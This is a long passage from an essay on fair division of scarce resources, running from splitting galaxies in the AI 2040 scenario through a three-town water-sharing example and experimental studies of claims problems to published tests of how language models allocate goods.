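The steward can correct a mistake in this year's division next year, but some divisions can't be corrected later. A proposal for one of these, the division of space, has provoked an argument. The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, and people and AIs then plan how to settle other galaxies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team put this material in an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that discussing which type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

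Nobody has a prior claim to a galaxy, so dividing galaxies is closer to dividing a common find than to a claims problem, and equal shares are a natural starting point. In the epilogue, everyone receives a share and may sell it. Leaving resources in space undivided would not be neutral, because, as Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns, a single country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize unowned resources in the solar system.

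The main objection to the sales is that the buyers would be whoever was rich when advanced AI arrived, and if human labour is worth little after that, sellers could never earn enough to buy their shares back. An equal division would then make one decade's wealth distribution permanent. Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and control of the companies passed to a small group. The stakes in space may be higher, because energy and matter could provide extra years of life, and a thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much of both as one.

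The equivalent for the towns would be permanent, saleable rights to a sixth, a third and a half of the reservoir. If Town A sold its sixth in a bad year, later generations there would have no claim, and a steward that sent them no water would be applying its rule correctly.

The prospect of such sales also gives people a reason to accumulate money now and to resist any safety measure that delays their profits. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the founder of Situational Awareness, said he was saving for such a purchase.

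A commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that the sales would happen on a large scale. If everyone owns a share of the reachable universe, there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even if most owners care only a little about their share. This is plausible, but the price could be very low if most people think a galaxy they will never visit is worth almost nothing. The comparison with Russia also has a weakness, since many Russians sold because they needed the money, while in the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, every citizen receives a dividend worth $1.6 million a year by 2035. People might still sell because they don't care about their share, and their descendants would bear the consequences.

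One of the scenario's authors, answering a different question in the same discussion, wrote that by this stage humans should mostly hand such problems to the AIs, and that the epilogue only sketches what a solution might look like. That makes the details less important, but it doesn't settle whether people should be able to sell their shares. *On owning galaxies* rejects the dispute's premise that property rights will survive such a transition, and treats that belief as a failure of imagination.

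If they survive, the authority dividing space could ban sales, as most countries do with votes and organs. But a ban would also block trades that both sides want, such as a sale by an owner who would rather have a larger home on Earth. *Splitting the sun equally* considers paying everyone an income from the resource instead, like Alaska's payments from oil. The income can be divided differently each year, so an early mistake need not last, although, according to the post, legal restrictions today could hold back useful development.

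A third possibility is to release the resources in stages, for instance a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. Later rounds could correct mistakes made in earlier ones. But if each round gave every person an equal share, anyone able to make copies of themselves could collect many shares, just as Town C gains under equal awards by registering its neighbourhoods separately. So before each round, somebody would have to decide who counts as one person.

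## Which divisions people judge fair and which they settle on

A steward needs a rule that the towns will accept, and the axioms do not establish which rules people accept. Some researchers study what people consider fair by asking them to divide money between strangers. Others let the claimants bargain or play a game for real money. People dividing money between strangers mostly do so in proportion to claims, while people bargaining for themselves end up closer to an equal split.

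### Judges with nothing to gain

In *Fairness in bankruptcy situations* (Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues, 2015), 109 students at the Norwegian School of Economics earned claims on imaginary firms. In each of 31 rounds, a student chose one of five firms and did 90 seconds of its work, such as adding numbers or counting black squares. A student who met the target earned a claim of 15 kroner on that firm. The computer then bankrupted three of each student's firms, leaving 35, 50 or 65 per cent of what they owed, and paired claimants of the same failed firm. The students then acted as arbitrators and divided the remaining money in other people's cases. They could not gain from these decisions, and no legal rule bound them.

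The published version, *Fairness in Bankruptcies* (2019), reports that about 85 per cent of participants endorsed the proportional rule. This figure is estimated from a model in which each arbitrator holds one of three ideals (proportional division, equal awards or equal losses) and tries to follow it, but makes errors. The model assigns a penalty of (y − m)²/2E to choosing y when the ideal award is m, where E is the money available, so large departures are less likely than small ones. The mix of ideals that best explains the 426 decisions is 85.4 per cent proportional, 11.5 per cent equal losses and 3.1 per cent equal awards. The standard error on the proportional share is 5.6 points, so the true share could plausibly be from the mid-seventies to the mid-nineties.

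The arbitrators' actual decisions varied widely. The smaller claimant got nothing in 16 per cent of cases, half the money in 21.6 per cent and all of it in 3.5 per cent. In 11.3 per cent of cases, the arbitrator gave someone more than they had claimed. The arbitrators also tended to favour small claimants. On the line of best fit, someone with 20 per cent of the claims received about 27 per cent of the money. Errors could explain this, because an arbitrator who aims at 20 per cent can err further upwards than downwards. When Cappelen and colleagues simulated decisions from their model, they got almost the same line.

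A large majority of the students said they had applied proportionality, which supports the estimate. But more than half said they were at least somewhat familiar with bankruptcy law, so some may have been repeating that law's convention of dividing proportionally.

### One judge, nine problems

Someone who chooses proportional shares in one case may not do so in the next. In *Equality preference in the claims problem*, Bosmans and Schokkaert (2009) gave 548 economics and business students in Belgium and Germany nine problems each. In each problem, three claimants had claims totaling €6,000, and only €4,500, €3,000 or €1,500 was available. For about half the students, the claimants were owners of a firm that could not pay their full salaries that month, and all of them had other income. For the other students, the claimants were pensioners whose contributions entitled them to more than the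 government could pay. The students picked the division they thought fairest from a list.

In three of the problems the claims were 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, which are the towns' claims multiplied by ten. With €1,500 to divide, the equivalent of 150 units of water, the students chose as follows:

| Division | Rule | Firm owners | Pensioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 500, 500 | Equal awards, Talmud | 8% | 17% |
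| 333, 583, 583 | Random arrival | 3% | 12% |
| 250, 500, 750 | Proportional | 70% | 55% |
| 150, 500, 850 | None of the standard rules | 13% | 9% |
| 0, 250, 1,250 | Equal losses | 4% | 2% |

The proportional division was the most popular in all nine problems, with 31 to 73 per cent of the choices. Yet only 36 per cent of the students who read about the firm, and 19 per cent of those who read about pensions, chose it every time. One or two per cent consistently chose equal losses. Nobody consistently followed any of the six other rules that Bosmans and Schokkaert tested, including equal awards and the Talmud rule.

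Part of the reason is that students disliked giving anyone nothing. In the firm version, the equal-losses division got 31, 22 and 16 per cent of the choices in the three problems where it gave everybody something. In the other six, it left at least one person with nothing and never got more than 5 per cent. Students also disliked giving the same amount to people with different claims, which counted against equal awards.

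Many of those who departed from proportionality chose more equal divisions when there was less money or when the claims were more unequal. The clearest case was a pension problem with claims of €500, €2,000 and €3,500 and a supply of €4,500. Only 31 per cent chose proportional division, which would have given the smallest claimant €375, while 47 per cent chose something more equal. The guaranteed minimum income in both countries was close to €500, and several students wrote that they wanted to protect a minimum.

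A floor would produce this pattern. With a floor of €500 and proportional division above it, these three claimants would get €500, €1,500 and €2,500 from a supply of €4,500; €500, €1,000 and €1,500 from €3,000; and €500 each from €1,500. The first two divisions were not on the list, so a student using this rule could not have followed it exactly. Some students who seem to have had no rule may therefore have had one that the questionnaire did not offer.

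### Claims based on effort, talent or need

Any of several differences between the pension story and the firm story could explain why students treated the pensioners more equally. The pensioners had no stated income besides their pensions, and the cut would last for years instead of a month. The students may also have thought that the owners had earned their larger claims through effort, while the pensioners' larger claims partly reflected talent.

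An online questionnaire published in 2022 varied some of these factors separately. It described either employees of an advertising department or members of a pension society, who claimed €30,000, €39,000 and €51,000 a year. The amount available was first €75,000 and then €45,000. The claims reflected either what people had put in (hours worked or money contributed) or something outside their control (creative ability or family situation). The claimants either had enough other income for their basic needs or had no other income. Each respondent saw one of the eight combinations and named the fairest division.

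The researchers kept 575 responses. Their percentages imply that 545 of these people answered the question about the fairest division, and 65 per cent of them chose proportional division. Another 10 per cent chose equal awards and 5 per cent chose equal losses. Support for proportional division varied by situation:

| Basis of the claims | No other income | Other income |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' hours worked | 68% | 61% |
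| Employees' creative ability | 70% | 64% |
| Pensioners' contributions | 72% | 69% |
| Pensioners' family situation | 53% | 68% |

Whether employees had earned their claims through long hours or talent made no significant difference, but need did seem to matter. Among pensioners with no other income, support fell from 72 per cent (48 of 67 people) when claims reflected contributions to 52.7 per cent (39 of 74) when they reflected family situation. The two sets of answers differ significantly at the 5 per cent level, but the researchers compared 28 pairs of situations, so one or two such differences could have arisen by chance.

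Those who abandoned proportional division in the case of need disagreed about what should replace it. Eleven chose equal awards, ten equal losses, and seven an option based on the Talmud rule, while seven preferred a division of their own. If claims measure what people need, it is unclear whether a fair judge should equalise what they get or what they still lack.

The questionnaire also included no division that left someone with nothing, as equal losses does to Town A when the supply is 200 units. The smallest award was €5,000. Leaving out such cases should have made equal losses more attractive, but it was still the least popular rule. About a third of the 87 people who proposed their own method wanted to guarantee everyone a minimum before dividing the rest.

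The answers provide no real evidence about the Talmud rule, because the questionnaire described it as the half-and-half rule discussed earlier, which switches from equal awards to equal losses when the supply reaches half of the total claims. That rule matches the Talmud rule at the two supplies shown, but not between them. With €59,000, for example, it would give each employee about €19,667, whereas the Talmud rule would give them €15,000, €19,500 and €24,500.

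### Who the worst-off claimant is

Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, kept the numbers fixed and changed only the story. They gave 164 students in Alicante and Málaga claims of 49, 46 and 5 on a supply of 20. The students could choose equal awards (7.5, 7.5 and 5), proportional division (9.8, 9.2 and 1) or equal losses (11.5, 8.5 and 0) in each of six situations:

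| Claimants | Equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors of a failed bank | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| Its shareholders | 6% | 68% | 26% |
| Charities it had promised to support | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| Creditors of a dead person | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Sons promised bequests | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Taxpayers | 11% | 56% | 33% |

Proportional division was the most common choice in all six situations, and 90 per cent of the students chose it more often than either alternative, but only 16 per cent chose it every time. Herrero and colleagues suggest that the students' choices in the sons' case reflect Spanish tradition, in which children inherit much of an estate in equal parts.

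The tax result is easy to misread because the 20 units were the tax to be collected, not the income left afterwards. "Equal losses" therefore took 11.5, 8.5 and nothing from incomes of 49, 46 and 5, which left people with 37.5, 37.5 and 5. If we count what people keep as their award, as in the tax example at the start, this is the equal-awards rule. A third of students chose this division, which protects the poorest taxpayer, and 11 per cent chose "equal awards", which takes that person's entire income.

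The charities' claims depended on their social importance, and equal losses had nearly as much support as proportional division, even though it gave the smallest claimant nothing. Herrero and colleagues link this result to a 2001 questionnaire on health care by Cuadras-Morató and colleagues, in which respondents slightly preferred equal losses. They suggest that equal losses suits claims based on need.

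Respondents may have been trying to help whoever was worst off both here and in the pension study, where concern for need led students to favour small claimants. The results seem to conflict because the person with the smallest pension is probably the poorest, whereas the patient with the largest claim to treatment is probably the sickest. The steward therefore has to know why a claim is large. Concern for need favours Town C if it claims 300 units because it has more people to supply with drinking water, but favours Town A if C claims 300 because it has more farmland to irrigate, while A uses all its water for drinking.

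### When the claimants bargain

*Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2004) compared the division people judge fair with the one claimants settle on. Two people had been entitled to 2,490 points between them, with the larger share going to the better performer, but only 2,050 points were left. Gächter and Riedl asked 59 students in Vienna how a neutral arbitrator should divide these points, and had other students bargain over them for money.

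The bargainers first took a general-knowledge quiz, and the better performer in each pair earned the larger claim. Two dice then decided whether the experimenters would pay the claims in full, which had a one-in-twelve chance. Otherwise, the pair had 15 minutes to agree on a division of the 2,050 points by exchanging proposals on a computer. If they failed, neither got any of it. The table shows the larger claimant's share:

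| Claims | Proportional | Equal awards | Average survey answer | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,640 and 850 | 65.9% | 58.5% | 65.2% | 57.3% |
| 1,980 and 510 | 79.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% | 58.5% |

When the claims were moderately unequal, the average survey answer was almost exactly proportional. When they were very unequal, the average was closest to equal awards, but 14 of the 29 students gave answers closest to proportional division and seven gave answers closest to equal awards. Gächter and Riedl also described the rules to a separate group of students and asked them to rank the rules. The proportional rule came first for 27 of 31 students with moderately unequal claims and 19 of 29 with very unequal ones.

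The bargainers paid much less attention to the size of the claims. The better performer's claim was 340 points larger in one version than in the other, but that performer's average share was only about one percentage point higher. The claims still mattered, because every agreement was an equal split when the experimenters left out the quiz and the claims.

Gächter and Riedl conclude that the agreements came closest to equal awards, which is true of the average ranking they use but understates how far the bargainers departed from the claims. When the claims were 1,980 and 510, the weaker performer received about 851 points on average, far more than the 510 claimed, which no rule in the theory allows. In this version, 15 of the 22 agreements were closer to a simple equal split than to any of the three main rules.

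The most likely explanation is bargaining power. Once the money ran short, neither person could enforce their claim, and both would get nothing if the talks failed. A quiz winner who insisted on a proportional share risked losing just as much of the money as a quiz loser who insisted on half. Gächter and Riedl add that people tend to confuse what is fair with what benefits them, and that some are tougher negotiators.

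So if the authority withheld all water until the towns negotiated an agreement, it would learn little about what they considered fair. The terms might depend on which town could hold out longest. Town A, which drinks its water and has no wells, could be forced to settle first despite having the strongest case. The authority could reduce this pressure by ordering the steward to apply a stated rule if the talks failed, but that rule would then affect the bargain.

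### Keeping to a rule after learning what it pays

In *When Norms are Abandoned*, Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025) studied how firmly people hold to a principle once they know how much they will earn under it. They asked 114 students in Japan to choose a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint investment. The students made this choice before doing a task that determined who in each pair would contribute more.

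The students chose how to divide a surplus rather than a shortage. If two people invested 400 and 100 and the pot grew to 2,000, for example, the students could choose an equal division (1,000 each), a proportional division (1,600 and 400) or "equal gain", which returns each person's stake and splits the profit equally (1,150 and 850). Equal gain was the most popular at 40 per cent, followed by proportional division at 35 per cent and equal division at 25 per cent.

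When two students who had chosen the same rule met, each could follow it or demand to negotiate. Students followed the rule in 74 per cent of these decisions, but the exceptions were mostly self-interested. Among students who had chosen proportional division, 89.5 per cent of those with the smallest stake abandoned it, compared with none of those with the two largest stakes. Among those who had chosen equal division, only the larger contributors abandoned it. When pairs negotiated freely, about half of the agreements were closest to equal gain.

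Unlike most pairs in Vienna, the students did not agree on an equal split. One reason may be that they got their stakes back if the talks failed, so the larger contributor would get more without a deal. In both experiments, agreements reflected what people could get without one.

### Games that decide in advance

Negotiation rules can determine the result even more directly. Herrero and colleagues had 300 students in Alicante play games in groups of three, with the same claims of 49, 46 and 5 and supply of 20. To make the shortage feel like a loss, they gave each player a sum of money and deducted the unmet part of the claim in every round.

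In each game, every player proposed one of the three main rules. If they disagreed, a procedure combined their proposals. One procedure cut each claim to the largest amount that any proposed rule would award that claimant, then repeated this with the reduced claims. It leads to equal awards whenever at least one player proposes the equal-awards rule, so the smallest claimant can always get their favourite outcome. Another procedure first gave each claimant the smallest amount that any proposed rule would award them, then repeated the process with what was left. This lets the largest claimant impose equal losses. A third procedure favoured proportional division in a similar way.

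The students quickly worked this out, and in all three games at least 96 per cent of rounds ended with the division that the procedure favoured. Telling the students a story about a bankrupt bank made hardly any difference. An authority that invites the towns to negotiate under such a procedure therefore chooses the division rule when it chooses the procedure.

The last game favoured no particular rule. Players received the award under their chosen rule only if most of the group had named it too, and otherwise they got nothing and paid a small fine. Nearly all the groups that agreed settled on proportional division:

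| | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With a story about a bankrupt bank | 55% | 89% |
| Without a story | 28% | 66% |

The figures are the percentages of rounds in which all three players chose the proportional rule. Self-interest could explain much of this agreement. The middle claimant did best under proportional division, and it was the second-best rule for the other two. Whichever alternative it was compared with, two of the three players would get more from proportional division. But self-interest does not explain why a story that left the payments unchanged made agreement more common. Herrero and colleagues think a shared sense of fairness also helped players coordinate.

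They warn that different claims might have produced a different result. With 400 units in the reservoir, for example, Towns A and B would both get more under equal awards than under proportional division, so a shared belief that proportional division is fair would conflict with their interests instead of reinforcing them.

### How far the results carry over

Most of these participants were students, many of them in economics or business. The 2022 questionnaire reached a wider public, although it spread through the researchers' contacts and social media and attracted far more postgraduates than people with only primary schooling. Postgraduates were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose proportional division than people with only primary schooling, but there were just 16 people in the latter group. Older people were also more likely to choose it, by about seven points for every ten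 years of age. Students may therefore support proportional division more than other people do because they are more educated, or less because they are younger.

The evidence on gender is mixed. In Japan, 43 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women chose proportional division, but answers to the 2022 questionnaire did not differ significantly by gender. About 70 per cent of the Norwegian arbitrators were men, so any real gender difference would affect how well their result applies to other groups.

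Evidence from outside Europe is also limited. The Japanese students supported proportional division less than most European respondents did, but they were dividing a profit and had different rules to choose from. The Ankara investment experiment described earlier measured how much students would risk under each rule, not which rule they thought fair. Neither result can show whether judgments about a shortage vary between cultures.

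Claims earned in a laboratory are also unusually clear-cut, because everybody knows who did the work and the claim measures it exactly. Proportional division therefore looks like a reward for effort as well as a way of honouring debts. The towns' claims come from an authority's promises, which may reflect population, history or political influence. The 2022 questionnaire provides some evidence that the source of a claim matters little, since people supported proportional division about as strongly when claims reflected talent as when they reflected hours worked, but it did not test claims whose basis respondents might think unfair.

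All these claimants also knew the size of each claim. In Gantner and Kerschbamer (2016), *Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem*, three people contributed to a joint profit in ways that were hard to compare and had to decide what each deserved. More than 600 people took part. Asking people only about the other two partners' shares produced results closer to what participants thought fair than asking only about their own. If the authority's records were poor, the steward might learn more by asking Town A about B and C than by asking A about itself.

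Experiments with only two claimants cannot show whether people prefer the Talmud rule or random arrival, because the two rules differ only when there are three or more claimants. They also cannot show whether people care about consistency, and no one in them can merge with one rival at the expense of another.

None of these studies followed people through a years-long shortage. A respondent who accepts equal losses once might reject the rule after seeing the same claimant receive nothing for the tenth time.

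### Whether the majority is right

Philosophers test theories of fairness against judgments about cases, so the judgments of several hundred people should be some evidence of what is fair. That evidence is most useful when the people judging have nothing to gain and their answers agree across different situations. By this standard, the surveys are strong evidence against leaving a small claimant with nothing, at least when the claimants are people who need the money. They also support proportional division when the claims are debts or earnings. The bargains are much weaker evidence, because the participants' interests and threats affected the result.

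But a rule can be popular for reasons that have little to do with fairness. In the firm version of the Belgian and German survey, with €4,500 to divide, 65 per cent chose proportional division when the claims were 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, but only 49 per cent did when they were 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500. Bosmans and Schokkaert found no economic reason for the higher figure and suggest that proportional shares may be easier to calculate for the first set of claims. The three towns' claims are in the same ratio as that set, so a survey based on them might exaggerate support for the proportional rule.

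The respondents judged particular divisions, or short descriptions of rules, without considering what would happen if claimants split their claims, forecasts changed or unpaid amounts accumulated. Someone who likes an equal split between three towns might change their mind after seeing Town C register thirty neighbourhoods as separate claimants. The surveys are therefore better evidence about individual divisions than about whole rules.

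The authority has a practical reason to consider public opinion, even when that opinion might be mistaken. Bosmans and Schokkaert argue that people's sense of fairness may be crucial to whether they accept a division. If residents of all three towns think proportional shares are fair, a steward that uses another rule will have to explain its choice every year, and some towns may stop cooperating. For this purpose, the residents' views matter more than those of students in Leuven or Alicante.

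Majority acceptance would not settle what the authority owes the minority. B and C claim five times as much water as A and may have many more residents. Even if most people in the three towns thought it fair to leave A without water, the authority would still owe A its 100 units, and A's residents would have nothing to drink.

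## How AI systems divide scarce things now

Researchers have tested people on claims problems for more than twenty years, but nobody appears to have published the same test for language models. An experimenter could easily give a model claims of 100, 200 and 300 units and a supply of 200, and see whether it divides the supply proportionally, equally or by equal losses. In existing studies, models hand out indivisible items, judge whether a share is fair, or decide which patient gets a kidney. In a separate line of work, an AI learns by trial and error how to divide money among human players. Almost none of the recipients in these studies has a claim of a definite size, so the results are only indirect evidence of what an AI steward would do with the towns' water.

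### When the law supplies the rule

The nearest thing to a claims problem comes from Islamic inheritance law, which gives certain relatives fixed fractions of an estate. These fractions can add up to more than the whole. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a half, a sixth and two thirds, which total 8/6. The law then applies the proportional rule, cutting every share in the same proportion, so the heirs receive 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2.

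Bouchekif and colleagues tested six models on 500 inheritance cases in Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, scored about 90 per cent, and the other five scored below 45 per cent. Most mistakes came early, when the models had to work out which relatives inherit. Gemini got the heirs and their initial fractions right in 373 cases, and in these it made only one mistake in deciding whether and how to adjust the shares. But only 44 of the 500 cases needed any adjustment, so most of the 373 needed none.

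The law had already set the rule, so Gemini's score does not show which rule the model would choose for the three towns. Current models can easily do the arithmetic for all three rules, but it is not known which one they would use if the authority simply asked for a fair division.

### Models as planners

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) put that kind of open question to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe to compare the models' answers with people's. In each problem, a few people valued the available items differently, and the model had to find the fairest allocation. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

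Their small example shows that "fairest" can have many meanings. One person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45, 40 | Neither envies the other |
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35, 35 | Both do equally well |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
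| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80, 40 | The total is highest |

People often chose the allocation that made everyone's value as equal as possible. The models rarely did so unless it was also free of envy. When a problem included money, people often used it to even out the result, but GPT-4o was the only model that did this to any extent. Unless explicitly told to be fair, the models tended to maximise total value.

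When Hosseini and Khanna instead gave the models a list of allocations to choose from, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal one. Their earlier answers may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding an equal allocation among many combinations, and not only a different idea of fairness. A steward with divisible water does not face this difficulty, because it can calculate any of the three divisions in a few steps.

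In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) ran a much larger test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They randomly generated tens of thousands of problems, typically with five people and fifteen items, and added 4,835 real ones from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods. By default, they told the models to allocate the items "fairly", without defining the word.

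On the generated problems, the models achieved 92 to 94 per cent of the highest possible total value, but their divisions created a lot of envy. Cookson and colleagues measured envy by comparing how much each person valued their own bundle with how much they valued a rival's bundle after one item was removed. In the worst comparison in each group, a person's own bundle was worth on average 35 per cent as much to them as the rival's remaining items under GPT-4o, 36 per cent under Claude and 17 per cent under Gemini. A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values always scores 100 per cent on this measure, and it still achieved 86 per cent of the highest total. The models created the most envy when some people valued everything more than others did, because the highest total then requires giving those people most of the items.

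A steward that knew only the claims and the supply could not act on this tendency. If it also knew about the larger harvests around Town C, it might take "divide the water fairly" as a reason to send most of the water there.

The test may exaggerate the tendency, because Cookson and colleagues told the models to return only the allocation, with no written reasoning, and giving each item to whoever values it most is an easy shortcut under that restriction. The layout of the data also mattered, since Claude and Gemini achieved higher totals when each line listed everyone's values for one item. All three models are two years old, and Cookson and colleagues left divisible goods for future work.

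Their most useful result for a steward is about how its instructions are worded. Defining the fairness criterion mathematically reduced envy, but the models' scores still fell as people's total values diverged. Scores for GPT-4o and Gemini stayed steady only when the prompt presented a pure mathematics problem and never mentioned fairness or the allocation of goods. Claude still favoured total value even then. An authority that wants proportional division should therefore write the formula xᵢ = λcᵢ into the steward's instructions instead of asking for a fair split. Cookson and colleagues also suggest that a model could interpret the facts of a case and leave the division to an ordinary algorithm. For example, the steward could read the towns' letters about faulty meters and let a short program calculate the awards.

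General principles seem to guide AI systems less reliably than formulas do. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had pairs of AI agents negotiate over intensive care beds, ventilators, medicines and nursing hours for eight patients. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two open models from 2024. One agent in each pair received documents on an ethical framework, such as helping the worst off or maximising total welfare, but these agents did not consistently follow their framework. The joint result was sometimes fairer than either agent's own proposal. The patients' needs are more like claims than tastes are, but the example profiles list only the kind of care each patient needs, not the amount.

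### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) put models in the position of a recipient. Each question described four people, usually pirates, dividing ten items, and gave the recipient's value for every item. It then asked either whether the recipient's share was acceptable or whether they would like to swap. Every model answered the same 1,500 questions that an earlier study had put to 150 people, ten to each person.

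| Model | Matches the individual's answer | Matches the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 67.4% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.9% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 60.0% |

Phi-4, a small model from 2024, agreed with people more often than GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of these models. The first column understates how well the models did, because people disagreed with one another. If three of four people accept a share, a model that always accepts it matches only 75 per cent of the individual answers. The second column removes this effect, and the newer and larger models still score lower.

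The models fell behind mainly because they were stricter than people. Among the kinds of share that appeared in both versions of the "acceptable" question, people accepted 80 per cent of shares when they saw only their own items and 86 per cent when they also saw everyone else's. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33 per cent and 19 per cent respectively. Most models approved nearly all envy-free divisions but far fewer of the approximately envy-free ones that people often accepted. The models were also less generous. A substantial minority of people made swaps that helped another pirate at the recipient's expense, while most models never did.

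Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 and found that the wording of the question largely determined which standard the models used. When the models saw only their own items, they mostly checked whether their share was worth at least a quarter of the total. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered their own payoff, unless the division was already free of envy.

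Researchers who study indivisible goods call the quarter test "proportionality", but it differs from the proportional rule. The test requires that each of n recipients gets at least 1/n of the total value. For three towns sharing 200 units, that means 66⅔ units each, which is the equal-awards division. The proportional rule gives Town A only 33⅓ units, so it fails the test. A finding that a model favours "proportionality" can therefore mean that it favours equal shares.

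An impartial steward might also judge differently from a recipient. Hosseini and Khanna found that giving a model the role of a participant changed its answers, while giving people that role had no significant effect on theirs. Han and colleagues warn that impartial judgments may show a different pattern, and that the problems they used leave out need, merit and past disadvantage.

### Choosing between two patients

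Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, studied cases in which need and other personal circumstances do matter. In each case, two patients who differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependents need the only available kidney. The researchers gave models 14 such pairs, 60 times each, and compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier experiment. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

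People chose against the majority 17.3 per cent of the time. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The models' figures seem to be based on each model's own most common choice, so they measure how uniform its answers are rather than how well they match people's. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured patients with fewer dependents, while most people favoured those with more.

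The models also combined considerations more rigidly than people did. In a second experiment, with 28 pairs, people usually favoured younger patients but sometimes chose an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. These four models gave one attribute strict priority instead of weighing it against the others. A steward that did the same might give Town A's drinking water absolute priority without being instructed to.

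When Dickerson and colleagues added a coin-flip option, people used it across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. A model that always picks the same kind of patient gives the other kind no chance, whereas on Broome's theory a lottery is the fairest way to allocate an indivisible good between equal claims.

Training helped only partly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of the four, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent accuracy in predicting further choices by the same people, but a simple decision tree did slightly better. When the trained models were allowed to flip a coin instead of choosing, they began to do so, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice.

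### Policies that an AI learned from players

Other researchers train an AI to find a good way of dividing money by trial and error. An early example is *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's game, one player starts each round with 10 coins and three others start with between 2 and 10 each. Everyone can put coins into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent, and a policy then divides the fund among the players. The AI learned its policy by trying to win the votes of simulated players, which were neural networks trained to imitate people.

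Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the other three players each contribute all 2 of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Dividing it in proportion to the number of coins contributed gives the rich player 8 coins and the others 3.2 each. Dividing it in proportion to the fraction of their coins that each player contributed gives the rich player about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. The AI's policy was closer to the second method, except that it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins.

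Real players voted between the learned policy and each of two methods that divide the fund in proportion to players' claims. The first method measures a claim by the number of coins a player gave, and the second by the player's sacrifice relative to their means. The learned policy won 60.8 per cent of votes against the first and 54.5 per cent against the second, although it had no reliable lead over the second when starting wealth was most unequal. It largely uses the second method's measure but adds a threshold.

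*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a resource that can run out. A planner divides a pool of up to 200 units among four players. Each player keeps as much of their share as they like and returns the rest, which grows by 40 per cent. If the pool empties, it never recovers. The AI planner's goal is to maximise the players' total earnings over the whole game.

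Koster and colleagues compared the AI planner with two simple policies and an even mixture of them, using 40 groups of people for each. Equal division encouraged players to keep everything, and only 5 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds. When each player's share was proportional to what they had returned in the previous round, 60 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds, but in none of these were all four players still receiving anything at the end. Under the AI planner, 65 per cent lasted, and more than half of those still had all four players. Players also earned far more in total under the AI planner than under proportional division, and their earnings were more equal.

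The AI planner cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also divided more equally when the pool was fuller. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024, preprint) describes a simple formula that imitates this policy. With R units in the pool, equal division gets a weight of (R/200)²² and proportional division gets the rest. The weight on equal division is 100 per cent at 200 units, about 32 per cent at 190 and about 10 per cent at 180, so the formula is close to proportional unless the pool is nearly full. Players judged the formula fairer and easier to understand than a retrained version of the AI planner, although the AI planner earned them more overall.

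This is not evidence against dividing the towns' water proportionally. In the game, a player who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and can never recover. Town A's claim, by contrast, stays at 100 units however little it receives. The towns would have the same problem only if the authority based their claims on recent use.

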